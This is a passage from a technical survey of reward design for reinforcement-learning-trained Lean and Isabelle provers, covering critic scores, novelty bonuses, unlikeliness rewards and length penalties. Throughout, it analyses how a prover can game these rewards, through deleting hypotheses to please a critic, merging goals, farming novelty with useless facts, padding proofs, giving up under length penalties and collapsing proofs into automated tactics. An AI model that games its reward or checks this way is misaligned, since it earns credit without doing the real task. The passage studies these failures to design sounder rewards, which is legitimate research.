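Some training algorithms also use a critic as a baseline, subtracting its prediction from the reward the prover receives. This is much safer because it doesn't change the average direction of the updates. But Tan notes that it is hard to predict from a partial proof whether the checker will accept the finished proof. GRPO avoids this problem by not using a critic.

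### Evidence from training on critic scores

There is little direct evidence of what happens when a formal prover trains on a critic's scores. George and colleagues suggest using LeanProgress as a reward but have not done so. Vamshi and Yang, too, used their critic only to guide a search with fixed provers.

The clearest example in Lean is *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes proof sketches with lemmas left as `sorry`. The reward combines three checks. Lean checks that the sketch is structurally correct, and a natural-language prover examines each lemma and can reject the sketch. A language model then judges the sketch's overall quality, including how closely it follows the informal proof and how much easier the lemmas are than the theorem. The reward therefore depends partly on a learned assessment of lemmas that have no formal proof yet.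 The first two checks limit how much reward the sketch writer can gain by exploiting errors in that assessment, but a true lemma that only looks easy could still pass them.

ProD-RL, the Isabelle prover described earlier, also uses a critic in training, to weight each proof by the estimated chance of proving its lemmas. Its gains come from the whole method, so they don't show whether the critic's estimates helped. Bailey and colleagues isolated the effect of a learned quality score and found a small benefit, but the score rewarded the model that writes practice statements, not the prover.

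An experiment by Lample and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test. In one version, the prover learned from the tactics the search preferred, whether or not they belonged to a proof. Those preferences depend partly on the critic, so the critic's mistakes could affect what the prover learned. In the other versions, the prover learned only from proofs of the target theorem.

| Training examples | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
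|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics the search preferred | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs found | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Shortest proofs found | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |

After learning from the search's preferences, the prover scored below its earlier 61.0% on the Metamath validation theorems. On the other two sets, however, this method did about as well as learning from all proofs, and most of the best version's lead came from keeping only short proofs. The results support training on proofs, but they don't show that the prover learned to exploit the critic.

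### A critic that prefers few open goals

The following made-up example shows how a prover could do so. Suppose the critic has learned to rate states with few open goals highly, because in successful searches these states are often close to the end. The table compares two opening tactics for `swap_and`.

| First tactic | State afterwards | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|
| `constructor` | `h : p ∧ q ⊢ q` and `h : p ∧ q ⊢ p` | 0.4 |
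| `clear h` | `⊢ q ∧ p` | 0.7 |

The tactic `clear h` deletes the hypothesis `h`. Lean allows this, and the resulting state is short and has a single goal, but the theorem can no longer be proved from it.

On a theorem this easy, the final reward would soon correct the mistake. Now suppose the critic gives the same two scores on a hard theorem, where splitting the goal leads to a proof with probability s. If the designer adds 0.2 times the score to the final reward, the average rewards are

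```
splitting the goal:       s + 0.2 × 0.4 = s + 0.08
deleting the hypothesis:  0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
```

Deleting the hypothesis earns more whenever s is below 6%. Under GRPO, normalisation also removes the protection that the small weight gave. If two attempts in a group delete the hypothesis, two don't, and all four fail, the two that delete it get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

*VeriGate* (2026), a method for mathematics in ordinary language, uses learned step scores only when every sampled answer in a group fails, and normalises them within the group. This keeps the critic's scores from competing with rewards for correct answers. But a prover trained this way would learn mostly from the critic on its hardest theorems, where most groups contain no success.

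Merging goals can also raise the score. A prover that needs to show `a` and `b` can restate them as the single goal `a ∧ b`, with the same work left to do. Lample and colleagues multiply the values of separate goals, assuming for simplicity that success on one is independent of success on another. Suppose `a` and `b` depend on the same trick, which the prover finds 60% of the time. The chance of proving both is 0.6, but the product is 0.36. A critic that rates every goal correctly would give the merged goal 0.6, so a prover rewarded for the score would learn to merge goals.

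As the prover learns such habits, its attempts move away from the states the critic was trained on. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the critic's average score rises while the prover proves fewer theorems. Nobody appears to have documented this in a formal prover. In a related test, Ji and colleagues gave Leanabell-Prover-V2 a hand-written bonus for tactics that reduce the number of open goals, and the model did slightly worse than with a pass-or-fail reward. They do not report that the model discarded hypotheses or merged goals.

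### Three ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to use the critic's score as a potential, with a value of zero when an attempt ends. If the starting state in the example scores 0.5, two failed attempts that stop after the opening tactic receive

```
constructor, then failure:  (0.4 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.4) = −0.5
clear h, then failure:      (0.7 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.7) = −0.5
```

The prover no longer gains by deleting the hypothesis, but the critic, like any potential, then has no effect on whole-proof GRPO. Crediting each tactic with only its own change would bring back the original error, because `clear h` would get +0.2 and `constructor` would get −0.1.

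Retraining the critic on the prover's current attempts can correct the critic's mistakes after the prover has started to exploit them. Once many attempts delete hypotheses and fail, the critic can learn from them that those states are bad. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, retrain a critic this way for a search that repairs failed proofs. After each round, they add new preference pairs, including pairs that rank a fresh start above a failed proof whose repairs never succeeded. With 256 attempts per problem, their 32-billion-parameter prover solved 110 PutnamBench problems with the critic and 104 when the search chose at random. The critic's score isn't part of the prover's reward, so the result doesn't show whether retraining would correct mistakes quickly enough if the prover were trained to raise that score.

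Retraining the critic also can't supply missing labels. If the prover never proves a theorem, labelling every attempt 0 removes partial credit for the ones that nearly worked, and labelling them with the search's own estimates may preserve the critic's errors. Retraining therefore helps most with theorems that the prover sometimes proves, where the final reward already provides a signal.

The third remedy is to use the critic only in search and train the prover only on accepted proofs. It has the best evidence, since the gains for InternLM2.5-StepProver, LeanProgress and HunyuanProver all come from search. It also helps training indirectly, because a search that proves more theorems produces more proofs to train on. But if the search finds no proof, the prover still learns nothing from that theorem, and running the critic takes extra computation.

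A critic used only in search can still influence what the prover learns. Wu, Huang and colleagues used theirs to rank every theorem their prover had not yet proved, and searched only for proofs of the more promising half. This saved effort in a project where 98.5% of the processor time went to problems that stayed unsolved. But if the critic wrongly gives some kind of theorem a low score, the prover gets no practice on it, and the critic gets no successful proofs that could correct the score. Giving every theorem some chance of selection would avoid this. Li, Tian and Wang do the same within a search by giving even the lowest-rated failed proof some chance of another repair.

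## Rewarding new proof states and unlikely proofs

A novelty bonus rewards a search or a prover for reaching a proof state it has not reached before, so it can supply a signal even if every attempt at a theorem fails. Unlike a critic, it does not have to predict which states lead to a proof.

### Why provers repeat themselves

With a pass-or-fail reward, a prover learns nothing from its attempts until one succeeds. Until then, it samples every attempt from the same probabilities, so it mostly repeats its most probable tactics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *LEAN-GitHub* that over half of the intermediate states in long Lean searches were duplicates, often with the same hypotheses under different names.

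Whole-proof models also generate repetitive proofs. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) sampled up to 64 proofs for each miniF2F test theorem from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7B model trained with GRPO. For 49% of the theorems, every sample opened with the same tactic. The model proved 42 theorems with 32 attempts per theorem and no more with 64, though this comes from a single random seed.

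Burton then forced the model to start from a fixed list of different tactics. With 16 attempts, it proved an average of 49.0 theorems over three seeds, up from 36.7. In single runs, rewording the instructions did not change the number of theorems proved, and adding meaningless comments lowered it from 38 to 25. None of these changes let the model prove any of the 117 theorems that two other provers had missed.

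Burton blames reinforcement learning for the repetition, but the evidence is weak. The base model used for comparison proved no theorems in these tests, although its developers report 29.7% with 128 attempts when they gave it example proofs. The trained model also scored only 17.2% with 64 attempts, far below its published 50.7%.

### RMaxTS

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, the same developers (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduce RMaxTS, a tree search that rewards new proof states. Each node of the tree is a proof state, and each edge is a tactic. The search repeats four steps.

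1. Starting from the theorem, the program moves down the tree. At each node, it either moves to a child or stops to expand the current node, whichever has the higher score.
2. The model writes the rest of the proof from the chosen state. Its prompt contains the tactics so far and the current state as a comment.
3. Lean checks the result. If it finds an error, the program discards everything from the error on and adds the remaining tactics to the tree. Tactics that lead to the same state share a node.
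4. The expansion earns a reward of 1 if it added at least one new node and 0 otherwise. The program records this reward for every choice on the path.

The search ends when it finds a proof, so until then all its rewards come from novelty. For an option that the program has chosen n times, with rewards R_1 to R_n, the score is

```
score = W / N + √( 2 · ln(N_all) / N )
W     = R_n + γ·R_(n−1) + γ²·R_(n−2) + … + γ^(n−1)·R_1
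N     = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)
```

N_all is the sum of N over all options at the node, and γ is 0.99. The rule is like the one in Vamshi and Yang's search, except that it discounts older results.

The discount matters because new states become harder to find as the tree grows. Suppose a branch produced a new state on each of its first 200 visits and none on the next 200. Its ordinary average is still 0.5, but its discounted average is 0.12, so the search leaves the exhausted branch sooner.

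The table shows the share of miniF2F test theorems proved with 4 or 16 searches, each of which generates up to 6,400 proofs.

| Method | 4 × 6,400 | 16 × 6,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Tree search without the novelty reward | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| RMaxTS without discounting | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| RMaxTS without the state in the prompt | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| RMaxTS | 59.6% | 62.7% |

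At the larger budget of over 100,000 proofs per theorem, RMaxTS proved six more theorems than independent sampling and four more than tree search without the novelty reward. These are single results without error bars, and they come from Lean 4.9.0, which has the flaw described earlier. With only 3,200 proofs per theorem, RMaxTS scored 55.0% and independent sampling 54.9%. The novelty reward therefore seems to help only in very large searches, and only when combined with discounting and the state in the prompt.

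The bonus guides the search but is not part of the training reward. Xin and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on the final reward alone, so it never learned to produce new states for their own sake. A useless new state only wastes computation.

### What counts as a new state

A search can waste a lot of computation this way if its test for novelty is too loose. The table shows four tactics that Lean accepts at the start of `swap_and`, where the state is `h : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p`.

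| Tactic | State afterwards | New if the program compares text? | New if it ignores names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rename' h => k` | `k : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p` | Yes | No |
| `have k := h` | `h : p ∧ q, k : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p` | Yes | Yes |
| `have e : 1 + 1 = 2 := by norm_num` | `h : p ∧ q, e : 1 + 1 = 2 ⊢ q ∧ p` | Yes | Yes |
| `constructor` | two goals, `q` and `p` | Yes | Yes |

Only `constructor` makes progress. Wu, Wang and colleagues remove duplicates that differ only in hypothesis names by renaming hypotheses according to the order in which Lean stores them. *LeanTutor* (2026) also ignores hypothesis names when comparing states but does not handle bound variables, so it would treat `∀ x, x = x` and `∀ y, y = y` as different goals. ViaLean, a Lean search that Xu (2026) describes in *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted*, ignores the names of both hypotheses and bound variables. It also rejects a proposed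 helper fact that matches the goal, an existing hypothesis or the trivial proposition `True`, which rules out the copy of `h`.

The fact `1 + 1 = 2` passes all these tests, as do infinitely many others like it. ViaLean also preserves the order of hypotheses, so adding the same two facts in a different order gives a different state. Three useless facts can produce 15 new states this way, or seven if the program ignores order.

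If a novelty reward merged all logically equivalent states, even a useful lemma would not count as new, because any lemma proved along the way follows from what the prover already had. A fact's usefulness may become clear only when a later step needs it.

Novelty farming here means collecting the bonus with useless states. It can keep the search away from better branches. Suppose a node has two options. The first adds another useless fact every time, so it always earns 1. The second has no new states left and always earns 0, although a rare tactic there would finish the proof. Under the formula above, the search tries the second option six times and never returns, because N for the first option levels off at 100 and the second option's score stops rising. Without discounting, it would try the second option about 16 times in 6,400 rounds. This is a worst case derived from the formula. Xin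 and colleagues do not report it happening, and it would require the model to keep producing useless facts on its own.

Adding a bonus for new proof states to the training reward would teach the prover to seek them even when they don't help it finish a proof. Outside theorem proving, *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) warns that agents with exploration bonuses tend to explore too much and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. *LightZero* (2023) multiplies its novelty reward by 1/300 so that the total bonus in an attempt stays below the maximum task reward of 1. In GRPO, however, such a weight has no effect when all attempts in a group fail, because their rewards then differ only in the bonus and normalisation cancels the weight.

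Failed attempts can also provide training data without a novelty bonus. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026), a prover that fails to prove its target may still have proved another formula along the way. It trains on those steps as a proof of that formula and can set the formula as a later goal. The final reward stays the same, though trivial formulas can still take up practice time.

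### How GRPO neglects unlikely proofs

A designer can also encourage variety among successful proofs. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used GRPO with 32 attempts per theorem to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, the version of the model before reinforcement learning, on 9,600 theorems. On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly improved pass@k for k from 1 to 16, but at large k the trained model did worse than the original.

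Better results at large k depend on reinforcing rare proofs. Suppose training raises the probability of every correct proof by 20%. On a theorem with a 50% success rate, pass@1 rises to 60%, but pass@512 is already almost 100%. On a theorem with a success rate of one in 512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

GRPO gives every accepted proof in a group the same advantage, so its formula does not favour likely proofs. In experiments by He and colleagues, however, training usually raised the probability of the correct proofs in each group that were most likely under the original model, but almost never that of the least likely ones. The researchers call this rank bias and suspect that the optimiser causes it. They found the same pattern in a small artificial task with 128 possible actions.

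### The unlikeliness reward

Their remedy reduces the reward for likely proofs. Rank the G proofs in a group from 1, the likeliest under the current model, to G, the least likely. The reward is then

```
r = R · ( 1 − 0.25 · (G − rank) / G )
```

where R is the final reward. In groups of 32, the likeliest proof earns 0.76 if it is correct and the least likely earns 1. A failed proof earns 0 whatever its rank.

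Suppose that in a group of four proofs, only the most likely and the least likely are correct. Their rewards are 0.81 and 1, and the advantages are 0.78 for the likely proof, 1.19 for the unlikely one and −0.99 for each failure. Without the adjustment, the advantages would be 1 for each correct proof and −1 for each failure.

Only successful proofs receive the bonus, so a model gets no reward for failing in unusual ways, but a group without successes still gives no signal. The program skips groups in which all proofs succeed, because normalisation would otherwise penalise correct proofs just for being likely.

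When nearly every proof succeeds, training can discourage a correct proof, although He and colleagues write that the final reward still determines whether a proof is reinforced or discouraged. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the failed one is the least likely, the most likely correct proof gets an advantage of −0.54, so training makes it less likely. This can help preserve variety. In the run that combined the unlikeliness reward with two updates per batch, the number of different proofs first fell and then recovered.

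Making several updates on each batch also reduces the problem. The first update can push likely proofs past GRPO's clipping limit, so later updates act mainly on the rare ones. Each extra update adds about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes about 190 seconds.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version proved in one pass through the data, with 32 attempts per theorem. The model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it.

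| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Three updates per batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two updates | 8,065 |

The last four versions also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. A control run with only this change stopped the decline at large k but brought no substantial improvement. The unlikeliness reward clearly improved results at large k but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2.

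In a final run on 11,000 theorems, the combined method raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained model scored 87.5%. On miniF2F, the gain was smaller, from 49.2% to 50.6%, and DeepSeek's model scored 51.2%. The two models trained on different data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

Standard GRPO does not always lower pass@k at large k. Xin and colleagues started from the same model, and GRPO raised its miniF2F score from 48.2% to 50.0% with 32 attempts and from 57.4% to 60.2% with over 100,000. By contrast, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* that one round of GRPO on a different prover raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32 from 72.8% to 71.3%, or about four theorems. The effect probably depends on the training data and settings as well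 as on the reward.

### What an unlikely proof can look like

The unlikeliness reward depends on the probability of the proof's whole text, not just its mathematical content. A correct proof of `swap_and` becomes less likely if the model adds an odd comment, renames a hypothesis or first proves that 1 + 1 = 2. Longer proofs also tend to be less likely. Twenty extra tokens make a text about eight times less likely even if the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The reward can therefore reinforce padding as much as a new idea.

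Ranking proofs by likelihood limits this effect, because an extremely unlikely proof earns no more than any other proof ranked last. By contrast, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), which rewards improbable reasoning steps in ordinary language, needed an extra penalty to keep a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the reward. Padding also stops raising the reward once it becomes common, because the padded proofs are then the likely ones. But for a given number of successes, a model can still raise its reward by making its correct proofs less likely than its failures, for example by padding only the proofs it expects to succeed. He et al. do not report such padding, and checking proof length and unused steps would help detect it.

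A designer could instead measure variety by the tactics or proof states in a correct proof, after removing comments, names and unnecessary steps. Burton's results suggest that varying tactics is more useful than varying wording, but they concern prompts rather than rewards. Burton leaves changes to training for future work, and nobody appears to have published a prover in 2026 that is trained with a reward for novel or diverse proofs.

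*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes several such rewards for language models in general, some for individual tokens and others for whole sequences. One method, i-MENTOR, gives its novelty reward only to incorrect answers, the opposite of what He and colleagues do. In a prover, this would provide a training signal in groups where every attempt fails, but it would reward only proofs that the kernel did not accept.

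## Penalising long proofs and slow checking

A bonus for unlikely proofs can encourage padding. A length penalty discourages it by giving the shorter of two accepted proofs the higher reward. The designer has to decide how to measure length and whether the penalty should also apply to failed attempts.

### Reasons for a penalty and what to count

A prover rewarded only when its proofs are accepted gets no extra reward for keeping them short. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Seed-Prover's Lean proof of Problem 1 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. People struggle to read such proofs, and Lean takes longer to check them. They may also make poor training data, since a model can have trouble learning from convoluted arguments. Slow checking also matters during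 training, because Lean has to check every attempt within a time limit.

Each of these reasons calls for a different measurement.

| What the designer counts | What a penalty saves | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the proof | Reading effort and training text | How long Lean takes to check the proof |
| Tactics in the proof | Decisions in a tactic-by-tactic search | How much each tactic does |
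| Search steps | Computation spent on finding the proof | The length of the finished proof |
| Checking time | Processor time | Whether a person can follow the argument |
| Length of the model's reasoning | Computation spent on generating text | The Lean proof itself |

A long search can end in a short proof, so search cost and proof length should be measured separately. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates them in a search algorithm that trains no model. The algorithm measures search cost as the dollar price of all language model calls, including reasoning, and lets the user set a price for each token of the finished proof. Money spent on a failed idea cannot be recovered, so the algorithm compares branches only by their remaining cost. In training, past search steps do matter, because penalising them changes how the prover searches next time.

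### A cost for each tactic

AlphaProof penalises every tactic. Systems modelled on it set the penalty at 1, so a proof with n tactics in a row has a total reward of −n.

When a tactic splits a goal, the designer also has to decide how to combine the costs of the subgoals. Kripner and Straka, who follow AlphaProof's search closely, give NanoProof a reward of −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree. This is the number of tactics on its longest branch. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe another open system inspired by AlphaProof, which likewise values a set of subgoals by the hardest one still unproved. Under this rule, the lowest possible cost of a goal g is

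```
cost(g) = min over tactics of  1 + max( cost(g_1), …, cost(g_k) )
```

where g_1 to g_k are the goals that the tactic leaves. If it leaves none, the maximum is 0 and the cost is 1. The rule applies only to goals that the prover can work on independently. Two goals such as 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5, where the prover has yet to choose m, stay together as a single state in both systems.

The `swap_and` proof from the first section has three tactics but a depth of 2, because the two `exact` lines are on separate branches. The gap between tactic count and depth can be much larger. Ten tactics in a row receive a penalty of 10, while a proof with 17 tactics receives a penalty of only 9 if the first tactic splits it into two branches of eight. Kripner and Straka intend this effect and write that the reward encourages short proofs with as much branching as possible, which suits a search that can explore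 separate goals independently.

Depth, however, can miss most of the length that a needless lemma adds. The lemma's `have` line adds one tactic to the main branch, but its own proof doesn't increase the depth as long as it is shorter than the rest of the main proof. QEDCartographer's product rule avoids this problem by counting the steps of every subgoal, and LEVER avoids it by adding up the costs of all subgoals.

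### Remaining length as a value estimate

When each tactic carries a penalty of 1, the critic's value estimate predicts how much of the proof is left. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof's estimate as the expected reward from the current state to the end of the proof, and interprets it as the difficulty of what remains. Under the depth rule, a value of −6 means the critic predicts that the longest remaining branch will need six more tactics.

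Labels for this prediction are easy to obtain because every finished proof tree shows how far each of its states was from the end. NanoProof learns first from human proofs in Lean's library, then from its own proofs. Its critic assigns a probability to each depth from 1 to 64 and takes the average depth, weighted by those probabilities, so it can't predict more than 64 steps.

The search in REAP gives a state with n predicted steps remaining a score of γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.98, a state five steps from the end scores 0.90, and one 30 steps away scores 0.55. When choosing between subgoals, the search instead prefers the lowest score, so it works on the hardest ones first. The proof needs every subgoal, so it makes sense to find out early whether the hardest can be proved.

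Remaining length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A state may be one tactic from the end, but that tactic may depend on a lemma the prover will almost never propose. Like LeanProgress, both critics also learn only from accepted proofs, so they have no label for a dead end.

The penalty steers the search toward short proofs, which become training examples. Late in training, REAP also selects among these examples, keeping up to two accepted proofs per theorem, those with the lowest estimated penalty. Neither system trains on failed searches, so the prover cannot learn to reduce its penalty by giving up.

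NanoProof proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test theorems with 16 attempts each, and REAP's 1.7-billion-parameter model proved 79.9% with 32. Neither result shows how much the penalty contributed. For NanoProof, Kripner and Straka measured the effect of only one technique, a way of sampling more varied tactics. For REAP, Wang and colleagues also used a separate model to look up relevant lemmas.

The penalty did not eliminate padding. NanoProof's original proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) had 30 tactics, and the pruning program cut it to the three mentioned in the first section. NanoProof also discards any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the same branch. In one run, this rule rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics.

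### When giving up earns the most

Penalising failed attempts for their length can train the prover to stop trying. Suppose the total reward is g − 0.01n, where g is the final reward and n is the number of tactics. On a hard theorem, the prover can write a serious attempt with 20 tactics, which succeeds 3% of the time, or write one tactic that is sure to fail. The table compares this reward with one that applies the penalty only to accepted proofs.

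| Reward | Average for the serious attempt | Reward for surrender |
|---|---|---|
| g − 0.01n | 0.03 − 0.20 = −0.17 | −0.01 |
| g · (1 − 0.01n) | 0.03 × 0.80 = +0.024 | 0 |

With the subtracted penalty, giving up yields a higher expected reward unless the success rate exceeds 0.01 × (20 − 1), or 19%. The prover would therefore learn to give up on the theorems it most needs to practise. Multiplying by the final reward solves this, because an attempt without a proof then gets zero reward, however short it is. ProD-RL's discount for long proofs is also multiplicative.

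Making a subtracted penalty smaller does not help under GRPO, because normalisation cancels the penalty's weight when every attempt in a group fails. With a multiplied penalty, every reward in such a group is 0, so the model gains nothing by giving up.

The multiplied form still needs a lower limit. As written, it gives an accepted proof with more than 100 tactics a negative reward, which is worse than failure, and hard theorems often have proofs that long. It can also favour the wrong strategy. An automated attempt with two tactics that succeeds 2.5% of the time earns 0.025 × 0.98 = 0.0245, slightly more than the serious attempt, although it proves fewer theorems. A gentler version is

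```
reward = g · (1 − 0.2 · min(n/100, 1))
```

An accepted proof then always earns at least 0.8. By the earlier bound, this limits the loss in success rate to a fifth. The serious attempt earns an average reward of 0.0288 and the automated one 0.0249, so the reward ranks them correctly.

NanoProof gives a finished proof a reward of −d and an unfinished one no reward, so it matters which attempts enter training. If a policy-gradient method treated the missing reward as 0, every failure would score higher than every proof. NanoProof avoids this by learning only from finished proofs. Jain and colleagues avoid it in their search by giving an unproved goal an infinite cost, so leaving a theorem unproved is always worse than proving it.

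### Length and automation bonuses in Leanabell-Prover-V2

Ji and colleagues tested three extra rewards for accepted proofs while training the version of Leanabell-Prover-V2 that started from Kimina-Prover. One depends on the number of tactics, which they take as a sign of elegance when it is low. Another is the average "power" of the tactics, according to a list that ranks automated tactics such as `ring` and `linarith` above simple ones. The last rewards tactics that reduce the number of open goals:

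```
R_goals = max( 0, 1 − goals after / goals before )
```

A tactic that closes the only open goal gets 1, and one that splits it gets 0, even if the split is the key step. The table shows scores on the miniF2F test theorems with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Reward in training | Score | Difference in theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 68.4% | – |
| With tactic count | 69.2% | +2 |
| With automation level | 68.0% | −1 |
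| With goal reduction | 67.2% | −3 |

The differences are too small to rank these rewards reliably. They give little reason to add any of the three, and Ji and colleagues kept the pass-or-fail reward.

It is also unclear what the tactic-count reward encouraged. Ji and colleagues intend it to favour fewer tactics, but their published formula adds the raw count, with a weight of 1, to the reward for success. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, accepted proofs with 20 and 5 tactics would receive rewards of 21 and 6. In a group containing these two proofs and two failures, the proofs' advantages would be 1.66 and −0.09, so training would slightly discourage the shorter proof. Subtracting the raw count with the same weight would be worse, because any accepted proof with more than one tactic would receive a lower reward than a failure. The code may have rescaled the count, but the formula as published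 does not support the conclusion that rewarding shorter proofs helped.

### Shortening proofs after the prover has found them

Training a separate model to shorten finished proofs can avoid the conflict between proving theorems and keeping proofs short. If the model fails, the original proof remains. Gu and colleagues built ProofOptimizer this way, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 145,000 theorems that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had proved. They measure length in Lean tokens, excluding comments and line breaks.

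Training began with expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof. Lean checked them, and the shortest correct version became a training example if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. This threshold kept the model from learning trivial edits. The next round started from the shortened proofs.

For reinforcement learning, the reward for turning a proof x into a proof y was

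```
R = (|x| − |y|) / |x|    if Lean accepts y and y is no longer than x
R = 0                    otherwise
```

where |x| is the length of x. Cutting 200 tokens to 50 earns 0.75. An empty or broken proof earns 0, the same as returning the original, so surrender never pays. Gu and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so groups with tiny savings have little influence.

They tested the model on 194 miniF2F proofs and 75 PutnamBench proofs, all written by Goedel-Prover-V2. A simple program first removed tactics that had no effect. The table gives the average further reduction per proof.

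| Model | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

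Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt reduction in proof length on PutnamBench from 6.9% to 14.9%, but lowered the best-of-32 reduction from 24.7% to 21.1%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, which also affects some provers at large k.

Shortening a proof repeatedly works much better than shortening it once. The program samples many shorter versions, keeps the shortest correct one and then tries to shorten that one. Gu and colleagues did this with the model from expert iteration, using six rounds of 64 samples and two of 1,024.

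| Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |

The average reduction per proof gives short proofs as much weight as long ones, and long proofs are harder to shorten. The total number of tokens therefore fell by less than this average, by about 78% on miniF2F and 45% on PutnamBench. The training reward also gives short and long proofs equal weight, so halving a 20-token proof earns the same reward as halving a 2,000-token one.

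### Effects on checking time and later training

Shorter proofs are usually faster to check, but not always. After repeated shortening, 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs ran more than 10% faster, including 22 that ran more than 50% faster. Of the 194 miniF2F proofs, 114 ran more than 10% faster, including 56 that ran more than 50% faster. Gu and colleagues also shortened Seed-Prover's proofs of four 2025 Olympiad problems, using about 3,000 GPU hours per problem.

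| Olympiad problem | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Speed-up in checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% | 1.02× |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% | 1.02× |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% | 1.25× |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% | 1.81× |

Problem 3's proof was barely faster to check after its text was cut in half, and some benchmark proofs became much slower. The slowdowns usually occurred when the model replaced an efficient argument with a short command that needs more computation, such as `interval_cases`, which tries every value in a range.

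Selecting proofs by a measure of checking effort reduces checking time more than selecting them by length. Gu and colleagues repeated the shortening on miniF2F with the same model generating candidates, but selected proofs by heartbeats instead of length. Heartbeats count memory allocations, and Lean can also use them as a limit. The number of proofs that ran more than 10% faster rose from 114 to 138, and the number that ran more than 50% faster rose from 56 to 81. No proof became noticeably slower.

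A designer can also add checking time to a cost per step. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) does this for Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. Each step earns

```
R = −(1 + β·b + α·t + τ·h)
```

where b measures the increase in the number of possible next moves, t reflects running time and h applies when a step exceeds its time limit. The other letters are weights. The program gives a timed-out step a second try with a longer limit before excluding it. In Lean training, a time limit acts as a cruder penalty of the same kind, and Kim and Yun suggest that theirs favoured shorter proofs.

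Shortened proofs may also be better training data. Gu and colleagues trained two copies of their starting model on the same theorems, one with the original proofs, averaging 147 tokens, and the other with shortened versions averaging 85. With 32 attempts per theorem, the copy trained on shorter proofs scored about 2 percentage points higher on miniF2F, which means it proved roughly five more theorems. Gu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but it fits the result of Lample and colleagues, whose prover did best when it learned only from the shortest proofs it had found.

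In expert iteration, theorems with short proofs can displace others from the training data. That could not happen in this comparison because both copies trained on the same theorems. The comparison does not test whether training on compressed proofs leaves a prover less prepared for harder theorems.

### How each count can mislead

The following proofs of `swap_and` each have a single top-level command.

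| Proof | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | The whole argument, which takes the two halves in reverse order |
| `(constructor; exact h.2; exact h.1)` | The original three tactics, now in brackets |
| `tauto` | Only that an automated tactic for propositional logic can prove the theorem |

A reward that counts top-level commands gives all three the same score and ranks them above the original three-line proof, even though the bracketed version is no improvement. Counting tokens instead favours `tauto`, the least informative of the three. On longer proofs, one heavy automated tactic can replace ten readable steps but require more computation from Lean. Jain and colleagues call proof length "easy to game" for this reason, and give the example of a goal that a single call to `nlinarith` closes without explaining the mathematics.

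Both effects have appeared in trained systems. Gu and colleagues found that many miniF2F proofs shrank to a single step, typically one call to an automated tactic. During REAP's reinforcement learning, proofs came to use fewer top-level tactics, but each contained more operations and automated solver calls. Wang and colleagues also saw real improvement, with later models introducing more useful intermediate claims and making fewer repetitive small changes. They did not train a version without the per-tactic penalty, so the move to longer commands may have had other causes. For example, a search that allows a fixed number of steps also favours commands that do more per step.

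Other ways to lower a count are possible but have not appeared in these experiments.

| Count | How a model could lower it | Why this would work |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in proofs only | Put more of the content into the statements of extra lemmas | The count skips statements |
| Depth of the proof tree | Move work into side branches | Only the longest branch costs anything |
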